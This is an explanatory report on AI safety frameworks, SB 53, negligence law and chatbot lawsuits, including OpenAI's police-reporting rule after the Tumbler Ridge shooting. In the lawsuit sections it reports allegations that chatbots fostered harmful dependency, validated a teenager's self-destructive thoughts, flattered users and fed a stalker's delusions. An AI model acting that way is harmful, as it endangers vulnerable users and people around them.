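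Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If SB 53 made the compliance framework binding, not the policy, the law's penalty for breaking a framework never applied to that commitment, and fear of the penalty is a poor explanation for the change. Competition is a better one, and it is the explanation Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave when he said rivals were "blazing ahead".

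OpenAI has also written a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for the Californian and European rules. OpenAI could use it in the same way to keep its legal obligations narrower than its wider policy, but having a separate document doesn't prove that it has done so. One of the looser passages, which makes crossing a threshold a matter of "holistic judgment", repeats wording OpenAI had already used in April 2025, before SB 53 became law. The document also describes OpenAI's precautionary ratings, which the law did not require.

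OpenAI's planned clarification of the misalignment clause would be more direct evidence. In the 2025 text, the safeguards column has no autonomy condition. If OpenAI adds one, fewer models will need the safeguards and the attorney general will have less to enforce. The change would reduce what the company has clearly promised, after critics had tried to hold it to the earlier wording, though OpenAI would say it was only recording what it had always meant.

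Stelling and colleagues found that vague wording was common before any of these laws. Companies also had other reasons to use it. Anthropic's compliance framework is therefore good evidence that one company limited what it promised in law, but there isn't yet enough evidence that SB 53 caused a wider retreat.

### How a minimum standard changes the incentive

Laws can reduce the advantage of a vague promise by requiring every large developer to include certain commitments. Suppose the law requires the precise promise in the identity-check example. A company then breaks the law by publishing the vague version, and the state can prove this from the document alone. If the state has a 90% chance of winning and a breach still costs $15 million, the vague promise has an expected value of minus $12.5 million. The precise promise is still worth $0 without better checks and $1.75 million with them,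 so the company has a strong reason to make the promise and improve its checks.

This works only up to the required minimum. A company that promises more still takes on more risk than a rival that meets only the minimum. The EU Code has this limitation too, since a company that adds a fifth risk to the four it must assess gives regulators another commitment to check. A legislature could reduce this problem by penalising a company less for missing a voluntary commitment than for falling below the minimum.

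A minimum standard also does not ensure that companies measure their models honestly. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that its strict commitments created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But if finding a model dangerous means an expensive pause, the people who decide have a reason to interpret uncertain results favourably, whether the company or the state made the rule. A legal minimum would therefore need outside checks on the test results as well as the framework's wording.

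Writing such a standard is difficult. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, and other defenders of SB 53 think the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to identify the best rules. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write technical standards, but she objects to leaving the job to the companies that must follow them. She points to US accounting, where an expert non-profit writes the rules and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees it.

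In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI itself urged California to add rules to SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. A company that has already promised a safeguard has a commercial reason to want the law to require it of everyone, because its rivals would then bear the same cost and face the same penalty. By contrast, the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal minimum for safety frameworks, according to Gallagher.

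## Can a company's own safety policy set the standard of care?

A company's safety policy can help prove it was negligent, but courts usually don't treat the policy as the standard of care, which is the conduct that negligence law expects of a reasonable company in the same position. How this applies to developers of general-purpose AI is still uncertain, because the best-known lawsuits have either settled or not reached trial.

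Someone harmed by an AI system cannot enforce SB 53, but can already sue the developer for negligence under ordinary state law.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

A negligence claim has four parts:

- **Duty:** the company had to take reasonable care to avoid harming people in the plaintiff's position.
- **Breach:** it took less care than a reasonable company would have taken.
- **Causation:** the lack of care led to the injury, and the company could have foreseen that kind of injury.
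- **Harm:** the plaintiff suffered something the law compensates, such as physical injury or damage to property.

According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), the general duty of care already covers AI developers and extends to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. It is less clear when a developer is liable for a criminal's use of its model. Some courts have let people sue manufacturers for failing to guard against misuse, while others have shielded companies such as gun makers.

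Suppose again that a criminal uses Company B's model to break into a hospital's network. The hospital would have to show that B owed it a duty of care even though the hospital was never B's customer, that a reasonable company would have checked users' identities, and that a check would have stopped this criminal. The hospital might have trouble even finding out which model the criminal used.

B's safety policy would be most useful for proving breach and foreseeability. If the policy lists cyberattacks among the risks B tests for, B can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen one. The policy would not show that an identity check would have prevented the attack.

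### The tugboats without radios

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed weather reports that had led other tugs to take shelter.

The trial judge in *The T.J. Hooper* thought that tugs on the coast almost universally used radios. On appeal in 1932, Judge Learned Hand found that only one company had equipped its tugs with them. He still held the tugs' owner liable, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) traces his reasoning to a comparison between the price of a radio and the value of the lost cargo. This was a shipping case about whether the tugs were fit for the voyage, but courts apply its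 reasoning to negligence generally.

Custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the question. When a company skips a precaution its competitors take, courts generally treat that as strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. A company that follows the custom can still lose if the custom is too lax.

This limits the protection AI companies would get from lowering their safeguards together. If OpenAI relaxed its identity checks to match a rival, each company could point to the other's conduct, but a court could find both careless. OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's marginal-risk argument may allow the change under company policy, but it could still be unreasonable in law.

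A plaintiff could also try to prove that taking certain precautions is customary in the industry. The plaintiff could start with the safeguards that most frameworks share, but would also need evidence that companies use them, because the frameworks show only what companies have promised to do.

### A company's own rules as evidence

Courts often let jurors see a rule that the defendant wrote and broke. California's Supreme Court held in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968) that jurors could consider a police department's rules on emergency driving, because an organisation's safety rules reflect an informed judgement about which precautions are practical. An AI company's framework is useful evidence for the same reason. For example, a company that has promised to monitor its models will find it hard to argue that monitoring is impossible.

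But a company's breaking its own rule does not by itself prove negligence. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a shopper slipped on a puddle and her lawyers relied on the store's employee manual. Indiana's Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had told jurors that the manual tended to show what Wal-Mart recognised as ordinary care. The court reasoned that a company may set itself a higher standard than the law requires, and should not be discouraged from doing so.

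A court that treats a company's safety promise only as evidence can apply the same standard of care to companies that made different promises. If the promise itself set the standard, a company that promised to check identities would be negligent after one missed check, while a company that promised nothing could skip every check and argue that its conduct was reasonable.

In *Negligence & AI*, Och (2026), of the law firm Hogan Lovells, warns that plaintiffs may present a company's internal policies and public statements as a duty the company imposed on itself. Och advises companies to keep their policies, but to make them realistic and follow them.

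Plaintiffs can also use safety promises to claim negligent undertaking. Someone who takes on protecting others can be liable for doing it carelessly, even if they had no duty to do so in the first place. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco in June, includes this claim alongside one for ordinary negligence. In similar suits, plaintiffs argue that AI companies took on a duty to users by setting up safety teams and publicly emphasising users' well-being.

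According to a defence-side analysis on Mondaq, however, courts have not accepted a broad duty based on general safety commitments, and these claims are likely to depend on how specific the promise was and whether the plaintiff relied on it. A precise framework would therefore be more useful to a plaintiff than a statement that safety is a priority, but few chatbot users have read either, so reliance may be hard to prove.

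SB 53 might give company policies more weight. When a defendant violates a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, a doctrine called negligence per se. If a large developer broke its framework and a catastrophe followed, the victims could argue that it had also violated SB 53, a safety statute.

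That argument avoids the objection in the Wal-Mart case, because the duty to follow the framework would come from the legislature. But a court might decide that SB 53 was meant only to support enforcement by the attorney general. The argument would also be of little use in today's chatbot lawsuits, since SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most harm to individual users.

### Safety improvements made after an injury

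Plaintiffs generally cannot use a defendant's later safety improvements to prove negligence. Federal and California rules of evidence exclude these "subsequent remedial measures" because a company might delay fixing a danger if the fix could be used against it in court.

The rule doesn't stop lawyers from introducing the improvement for another purpose, such as answering a company's claim that the safeguard was not feasible. It also covers only improvements made after the injury. If a company adds a safeguard in October, someone the model harmed in September cannot use the change to prove fault, but someone harmed in December can, perhaps by showing that the company switched the safeguard off for some customers. The rule doesn't exclude a decision to weaken a safeguard, because that is not an improvement.

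Whether a jury hears about a later safety change also depends on the kind of claim. Most chatbot plaintiffs allege strict product liability as well as negligence. Under strict liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. California's Supreme Court decided in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's exclusion does not apply to strict product liability, whereas the federal rule covers both types of claim. A state jury in San Francisco might therefore hear about a later change to ChatGPT as evidence of a defect, with an instruction to ignore it when deciding negligence. A federal jury would usually not hear about it for either purpose.

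Most federal courts exclude evidence of later safety measures only when the defendant took them. A rival's later safeguard may therefore be admissible, though it is stronger evidence of what was possible at the time of the injury if it appeared soon afterward.

### Rivals' policies and outside standards

Rivals' frameworks and outside standards avoid the problem of punishing a company for its own ambition, but they have weaknesses of their own.

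| Document | What it can help to show | The company's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant's own policy | It knew of the danger and thought the safeguard practical | It chose to do more than the law requires |
| A rival's policy | The safeguard was available, and perhaps customary | The rival is unusually cautious or sells a different product |
| An outside standard | Experts outside the company recommended the precaution | The standard is voluntary and too general |

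The best-known outside standard is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. NIST published it in 2023 as voluntary guidance that organisations can adapt to their needs and resources. In a 2024 companion document on generative AI, NIST suggests making a plan "to halt development or deployment" of a system that poses unacceptable risk.

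*Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's post for the Future of Privacy Forum, says in its summary that courts "are already using" frameworks like NIST's to define the standard of care. The body says only that courts can use them. For the general rule, the post cites *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000), about a child's injury on a school playground, and *Cook v. Royal Caribbean Cruises* (2012). Both cases predate NIST's framework, and neither concerns AI.

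The older cases do support the weaker claim. The *Elledge* court called industry standards "often highly probative", and the *Cook* court accepted that advisory guidelines are admissible but not conclusive. A judge could apply the same reasoning to NIST's framework, but Fryc gives no example of a judge who has done so.

Fryc also argues that following recognised standards can help a company avoid punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. But Fryc notes that courts have disregarded compliance when a manufacturer resisted a safer design to save money, knew about a remaining danger and failed to warn of it, or knowingly put people at risk. An AI company's internal test results could therefore matter more than a certificate of compliance, because they may show what the company knew.

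Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards "already carry legal force" through negligence law, and that the accepted standard for frontier developers includes a plan to halt dangerous development. In their view, a company without such a plan would be in breach of its duty and liable for the resulting damage. They conclude that many AI companies already appear to be in breach.

Their argument rests on *The T.J. Hooper*, which held that common practice does not excuse an unreasonable omission. They reason that a company therefore cannot defend its lack of a halt plan by showing that the rest of the industry lacks one too. They add that courts would presumably find NIST's recommendations reasonable because of the agency's even-handed reputation and its consultations.

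The argument skips steps between evidence and liability. *The T.J. Hooper* lets a judge reject an industry's custom as too lax, but it doesn't make every outside recommendation compulsory. Judge Hand still had to decide whether a radio was worth having. NIST's halt plan is a suggested action in a voluntary document. A plaintiff would also have to show that a plan would have prevented the injury. If a chatbot gave one user dangerous advice, the company's lack of a plan for stopping a training run probably made no difference.

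### Weighing the cost of a safeguard

Judge Hand later turned the comparison into a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, he wrote that a precaution is due when:

B < P × L

B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a danger completely, so the useful comparison is between a precaution's cost and the expected loss it would prevent.

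The hospital's lawyers could take some of these numbers from published documents. Suppose B's system card reports that the model succeeded in 40% of simulated attacks. Simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones, so an expert puts the real success rate at 20%. The expert also estimates a 10% chance that a criminal will try the model on a hospital in any one year. The probability of a successful attack is then:

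P = 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2% a year

If an attack has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost $300 million, the expected loss is $6 million a year. If identity checks would stop three-quarters of these attacks, they would reduce the probability to 0.5% and the expected loss to $1.5 million, saving $4.5 million a year.

A rival's spending can be used to estimate the cost. If Company A spends $2 million a year to check two million customers, it pays $1 per customer. Company B has four million customers, so its checks should cost about $4 million a year. That is less than the $4.5 million the checks would save, so under the formula, leaving them out counts against Company B.

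Small changes in these estimates would reverse the result. If the checks also drove away customers worth $1 million in profit, they would cost B $5 million. If they stopped only half of the attacks, they would save $3 million. B's lawyers would argue for both revised figures, and could cite the same system card as evidence that B had measured the danger before release and reasonably thought it small.

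Real system cards rarely give such a number. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on simulated network attacks, for example, doesn't account for how many criminals would attempt such attacks, which networks they would choose or how well OpenAI's other safeguards would work. A plaintiff would need an expert to estimate these, and most juries would weigh the factors without calculating anything.

The formula also shows why lawsuits alone are a weak deterrent against catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $10 million, so a precaution that removed the risk would be reasonable if it cost less than that. But a company worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $1 million. If it cared only about its finances, it would reject a $5 million precaution that is reasonable under the law.

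### Whether courts should set the standard

van der Merwe and colleagues conclude from problems like this that regulation should do most of the work, with negligence law filling the gaps. They still see advantages in lawsuits. Judges can consider each case on its facts without waiting for a regulator to update a rule, and companies may find it harder to influence dozens of courts than one agency. The prospect of paying damages also gives companies a reason to do more than regulations require.

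They acknowledge a serious drawback: companies may avoid investigating a danger because their test results could later help a plaintiff. A system card that reports a worrying result warns the public, but a plaintiff's lawyer could also use it as evidence. Legislatures could respond by requiring companies to test and document risks, or by making good documentation count in a company's favour. SB 53 has since taken a version of the first approach, although it lets developers decide how thoroughly to look for risks.

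Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI companies' safety, is more doubtful about leaving the standard to courts. In its essay on the duty of care, Fathom accepts that AI companies should not have a broad exemption from liability, but objects that judges and juries without technical expertise decide what was reasonable only after someone has been hurt. By then, it argues, the technology will have changed so much that the verdict is unlikely to help companies decide what to do next. Fathom wants experts to define reasonable care in advance and keep the definition up to date.

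Delay is a problem because a case can take years, and a verdict in 2029 about a model from 2024 may offer little guidance on safeguards for AI agents. But Fathom probably overstates how quickly verdicts become useless. A ruling that a company must act on its own test results would apply to any model. Expert witnesses already help jurors judge surgeons and aircraft makers.

Finding independent experts may be harder in AI. van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies whose conduct they would have to assess. Fathom's preferred approach has the same problem, because its expert bodies would draw on the same small group of people.

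### What courts have decided about chatbots

The most important early case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters, after her teenage son killed himself. She alleged that he had developed a harmful dependency on one of its chatbots.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's case to continue, including claims for negligence, defective design and failure to warn. According to Fathom, the judge let the negligence claim proceed because Garcia alleged that the developers knew of the dangers and created a foreseeable risk by releasing the chatbot anyway. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech.

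Commentators disagree about whether the ruling made the chatbot a "product". The classification matters because strict product liability generally does not apply to services. Mondaq describes the question as still open. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's allegations concerned its design. The second account is closer to the order, in which the judge treated the app as a product for claims about its defects but not for claims about ideas the characters expressed.

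The judge ruled early in the case, assuming that Garcia's allegations were true and asking whether they would give her a legal claim. The parties settled before she had to prove them. *Garcia* therefore supports the view that a chatbot developer can owe its users a duty of care, but it doesn't establish what reasonable care requires.

*Raine v. OpenAI* raises similar questions. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. They allege that ChatGPT validated his self-destructive thoughts. Their amended complaint quotes the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. They allege that OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with instructions to stay in the conversation and offer support.

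If the Raines can prove that allegation, the history of the rules would be stronger evidence than a single version. An old instruction to refuse would suggest that OpenAI had considered refusal practical. OpenAI could answer that abruptly ending a conversation might endanger a suicidal user, and that it changed the rule to make ChatGPT safer. The court would then have to judge why OpenAI changed the rule as well as what it said.

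OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". This is mainly an argument about causation, but it also shows that a company can use its own rules in its defence, since a use is unauthorised only if the company has prohibited it.

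On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge combined *Raine* with eleven other suits for joint management, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). The judge paused all twelve cases, including arguments about whether the complaints were legally sufficient, until a trial judge took over.

The lawyers who asked for the joint proceeding described chatbot litigation as a new field with few appellate rulings to guide the trial judge. They based their case on features such as ChatGPT's lasting memory, human-like manner and tendency to flatter users. They also alleged a "complete lack of regulatory or industry oversight or safeguards". If that were true, the plaintiffs could not rely on a careful industry custom and would need to argue, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, that the whole industry had fallen behind.

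Several of the coordinated suits also rely on negligence per se. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), four of the eight cases in the original request allege that OpenAI violated California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. These plaintiffs ask the court to take the standard of conduct from a criminal statute, so OpenAI's own policies matter less to that part of their case.

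By August, trial judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing the cases. He approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The article also describes Microsoft as a defendant. As of December 2026, there appears to have been no trial and no ruling on whether OpenAI was negligent.

Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In Florida, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that the company argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that OpenAI isn't liable for a criminal's use of factual information. Other suits concern whether a company must report a user who seems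 dangerous.

A procedural ruling from April 2026 suggests that courts will examine which specific dangers a company knew about. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a federal wrongful-death suit, while the San Francisco cases continued. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. On that reasoning, a system card that discusses hacking would do little to prove that OpenAI knew ChatGPT might encourage suicide.

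The pending chatbot cases are an imperfect test of frontier safety frameworks because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no capability levels for suicide or emotional dependence. Behaviour rules, safety tests and internal messages are more useful to the plaintiffs. National Law Review predicts that they will demand internal evaluations, model cards and records of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

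Cases about other technologies have had mixed results. In March 2026, state court verdicts in New Mexico and California held social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). But in December 2025, a federal court in New York dismissed claims that a gambling app's design had caused addiction, because New York product liability law requires physical injury.

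### Laws that reward following a recognised framework

Some states give companies a legal advantage, called a safe harbour, for following an outside framework. It is often an affirmative defence, which protects a company that proves it followed the framework, even if it otherwise broke the law.

Texas has enacted such a defence for companies that comply with NIST's framework or another recognised one. Fryc describes it as part of a wider movement towards using voluntary standards in liability law, but it applies only to actions to enforce the state's AI act, which the attorney general alone can bring. It does not block an injured person's negligence suit, though a company could still show the jury its compliance as evidence of care.

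Colorado's original AI Act required companies using certain AI systems to run a risk management programme in line with NIST's framework, an international standard called ISO 42001 or an equivalent. Developers and users of AI who complied with one of these could also raise a defence against the attorney general. A state working group later proposed removing the references to outside standards.

Bills introduced in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would go further and protect companies from product liability suits. To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system "consistent with industry best practices" and give the state attorney general a data sheet covering the system's intended uses, training data, known risks and red-teaming results. Companies that only use the system would need a risk management framework based on outside standards.

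These bills would give company practice more legal force than negligence law does. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court can find an entire industry careless, but a safe harbour that depends on "industry best practices" could shield a developer from liability if it matched its best competitors, even if all of them had ignored a cheap and effective safeguard. The companies would also have some control over the test, because their own conduct would help define best practice.

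van der Merwe and colleagues warn that this kind of shield could freeze safety practices while the field is still young, since a company gains little legal protection from doing more than the shield requires. Supporters can reply that companies need to know in advance what is enough, and that a jury's verdict years later comes too late to guide them. A rebuttable presumption would be a compromise. The court would assume that a company following the recognised framework had taken reasonable care, but an injured person could still win by proving that the framework had left out a precaution worth taking.

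## How did OpenAI's rule on reporting dangerous users become a public standard?

OpenAI has its own rule on when staff should tell the police about a ChatGPT user. The rule became a reference point in February 2026, after a user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier without contacting the police. Canadian ministers pressed the company to strengthen the rule, and victims' families and the province now cite OpenAI's decision in court. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI was negligent.

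The rule concerns what a user seems likely to do and is separate from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers model capabilities. SB 53 would not have required a report either, because its reporting duty does not cover individual users who seem dangerous.

### The rule in 2025

OpenAI's blog post *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) describes how the company handled users who seemed to be planning to harm others. Automated systems passed their conversations to a small team that was trained on the company's usage policies and could ban accounts. If reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI said it "may refer" the case to law enforcement. It did not report users who threatened only to harm themselves, because it considered those conversations uniquely private.

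The word "may" left OpenAI free not to report even an imminent threat. The post also did not explain how soon an attack had to be to count as imminent, or who decided if reviewers disagreed.

OpenAI published this text two months after reviewing the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, so staff may not have applied this exact rule in June. According to The Decoder, a spokesperson later gave nearly the same threshold, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

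### From the flag to the new rule

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged her account, and about a dozen employees discussed alerting Canadian police. Management decided against it, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI banned the account, but Van Rootselaar opened a second one, which the company discovered only after the shooting.

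On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account after attack* (2026) recounts that the public learned of the earlier flag from the Journal about ten days later.

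Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February. Two days later O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI. She explained that staff had not found "credible and imminent planning" in June, and she made several commitments:

- a direct point of contact for Canadian police, which the ministers had requested
- work with the government and experts on the criteria for referrals, with more openness about reports to police
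- better detection of banned users who open new accounts
- periodic reviews of the thresholds that automated systems use to detect possible violence

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had already made its referral criteria more flexible, and that it would report the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. The company had started refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", apparently before the shooting. Canadian pressure therefore seems to have led OpenAI to make the new commitments and describe its criteria publicly, but it may not have caused the revision.

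OpenAI published the revised rule on 28 April in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

| | Published August 2025 | Published April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of risk | "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
| What OpenAI does | "may refer" the case to police | "we notify law enforcement" |
| Target, means and timing of the attack | Not mentioned | The user need not have discussed them explicitly |
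| Who assesses the case | A small team trained on usage policies | Trained staff, with mental health and behavioural experts for difficult cases |
| The shooter's first account | Not reported in June 2025 | OpenAI says it would report it |

The risk must still be imminent. The main change is in what evidence reviewers can accept. A user who describes a shooting without naming a school or date might not have met the old criteria, but a reviewer can now infer the danger from the rest of the conversation. "We notify" is also a firmer promise than "may refer", so a future plaintiff could more easily argue that OpenAI had broken it.

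### What the families and British Columbia allege

The parents of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the shooter critically wounded, brought the first suit on 9 March (Associated Press, 2026). They sued in Canada, but their lawyers later said they were withdrawing that case. Seven families sued in California on 29 April, according to *Seven Tumbler Ridge families file lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (Knight, 2026). Thirty more people who were at the school, including students and teachers, sued on 2 September. They accuse OpenAI and Altman of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooting.

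The private plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Their argument implies a lower threshold for reporting than OpenAI's, since a threat can be credible before an attack is imminent.

The plaintiffs also allege in the September complaints that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators, and that Altman approved the decision. They make this claim "on information and belief", meaning that they think it is true but don't yet claim direct knowledge. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said that the investigators report to him and that neither politics nor public relations played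 a part. His denial does not settle whether the investigators recommended a report.

British Columbia and the local school district sued OpenAI on 21 September. According to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*, they allege negligence, aiding and abetting, and a defective product. They want compensation, including the cost of a new school, and a court order to prevent a repeat. The province also alleges that OpenAI's leadership rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police (Varona, 2026, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

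The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, described a lower threshold for reporting than the families did. She said OpenAI knew that "serious things were happening in that chat" and failed to report them. "Serious" covers far more conversations than "imminent", though she was speaking at a news conference, not proposing a legal test. In its complaint, the province asserts that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack. To prove that, it would have to show what the police would have done with a report in June 2025, eight months before the shooting.

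Both sets of plaintiffs cite OpenAI's own review as proof that the company knew of the danger. Gebala's complaint quotes the automated label on the account, "gun violence activity and planning", and the province calls the harm "not just foreseeable but known". The label shows only how software classified the conversations, and the ban shows that OpenAI found a breach of its usage policy. If the plaintiffs can prove that trained investigators recommended calling the police, that would be much stronger evidence that OpenAI understood the danger.

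The revised criteria may help the plaintiffs too. If OpenAI loosened them before 10 February, the rule that keeps later safety improvements out of negligence cases would not apply. The plaintiffs could also ask why OpenAI did not recheck accounts it had recently banned under the stricter criteria.

OpenAI apologised in April, when Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". It has asked the judge to dismiss the families' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they involve local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). This argument does not depend on whether OpenAI's reporting threshold was reasonable. The Standard's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* points out that a Canadian court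 would probably award much less money.

Sharma responds that OpenAI decided in California not to report the user. In November the province added that the chat logs and internal review records are in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*).

On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the shooter's chat logs, with narrow redactions for material such as advice on making weapons. OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and a US law on the disclosure of electronic communications. The judge found these arguments insufficient, noting that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it (CityNews, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). She did not decide whether OpenAI was negligent, but outsiders will be able to compare the conversations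 with OpenAI's reporting threshold, although, unlike the reviewers in June, they will know what happened next.

### A ban that a reviewer reversed

An anonymous woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco in April 2026, in *Doe v. OpenAI*, alleging that ChatGPT fed the delusions of her former boyfriend, who was stalking her. According to her complaint, which the Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* quotes, OpenAI's automated system flagged the man for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025 and deactivated his account. The next day, the complaint alleges, a human reviewer decided that this was a mistake and restored the account, although it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was targeting.

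Doe reported him to OpenAI in November. She alleges that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and then did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs accept that OpenAI was right to ban the shooter but fault it for not calling the police. Doe objects to OpenAI's decision to let a banned user back in. One of her claims is negligent entrustment (carelessly giving something to a person likely to cause harm with it). That claim does not require her to show that an attack was imminent. She also wants a court to make OpenAI warn people identified as targets in its records, which goes further than the revised rule on notifying the police.

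These are allegations, and OpenAI has a general answer to the claim about the reviewer. In its April policy, OpenAI explains that people check automated flags because software may miss a user's intent, so overturning a flag is part of a reviewer's job. The dispute would be over whether this reversal was reasonable. The warning Doe says she sent in November would be harder to explain as a software error.

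### Whether the rule has spread

The clearest evidence of the rule's influence comes from the Canadian government and the lawsuits. O'Leary offered to help bring together the government, industry and local groups to develop best practices for police referrals. That could lead other companies to adopt OpenAI's criteria, but the offer does not show that any have. A rival policy that treated an unstated target, means or date as OpenAI's does would be better evidence, though the rival could be responding to the lawsuits or expert advice rather than copying OpenAI directly.

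Sharma has asked the federal government to change Canada's Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held accountable for crimes arising from their technology. That would punish companies for their part in a crime, whereas a reporting law would set out when they must call the police. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that incidents like Tumbler Ridge show the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. Van Dort (2026), in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, also treats the case as a reason to consider a legal framework for reporting.

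A legislature could start from OpenAI's revised rule, but it would have to settle two questions the company can leave to its staff: how to define "credible" and "imminent", and which police force should receive a report when the user and the company are in different countries. In 2025, heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* noted that OpenAI might need a user's location to contact the right authority.

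### Privacy, false alarms and the incentive not to look

Before Tumbler Ridge, critics objected that OpenAI might report too much. Al-Sibai wrote in Futurism that people were "incensed" to learn in August 2025 that the company scanned conversations and might call the police. People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else, and some may stop seeking help if they fear a police visit. This is a strong objection to scanning everyone's conversations, but a weaker one to reporting a conversation that employees have read and judged to contain a credible threat, since much of the intrusion has already happened.

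False alarms are a problem because attackers are so rare. O'Leary's letter refers to hundreds of millions of users. Suppose ChatGPT has 500 million, of whom 100 are planning a serious attack. An automated system catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users, or about 50,000 people. Human reviewers then decide whom to report:

| | Strict criteria | Looser criteria |
|---|---|---|
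| Attackers reported | 80 | 85 |
| Share of wrongly flagged users reported | 1% | 5% |
| Other people reported | 500 | 2,500 |
| Share of reports that concern an attacker | 14% | 3% |

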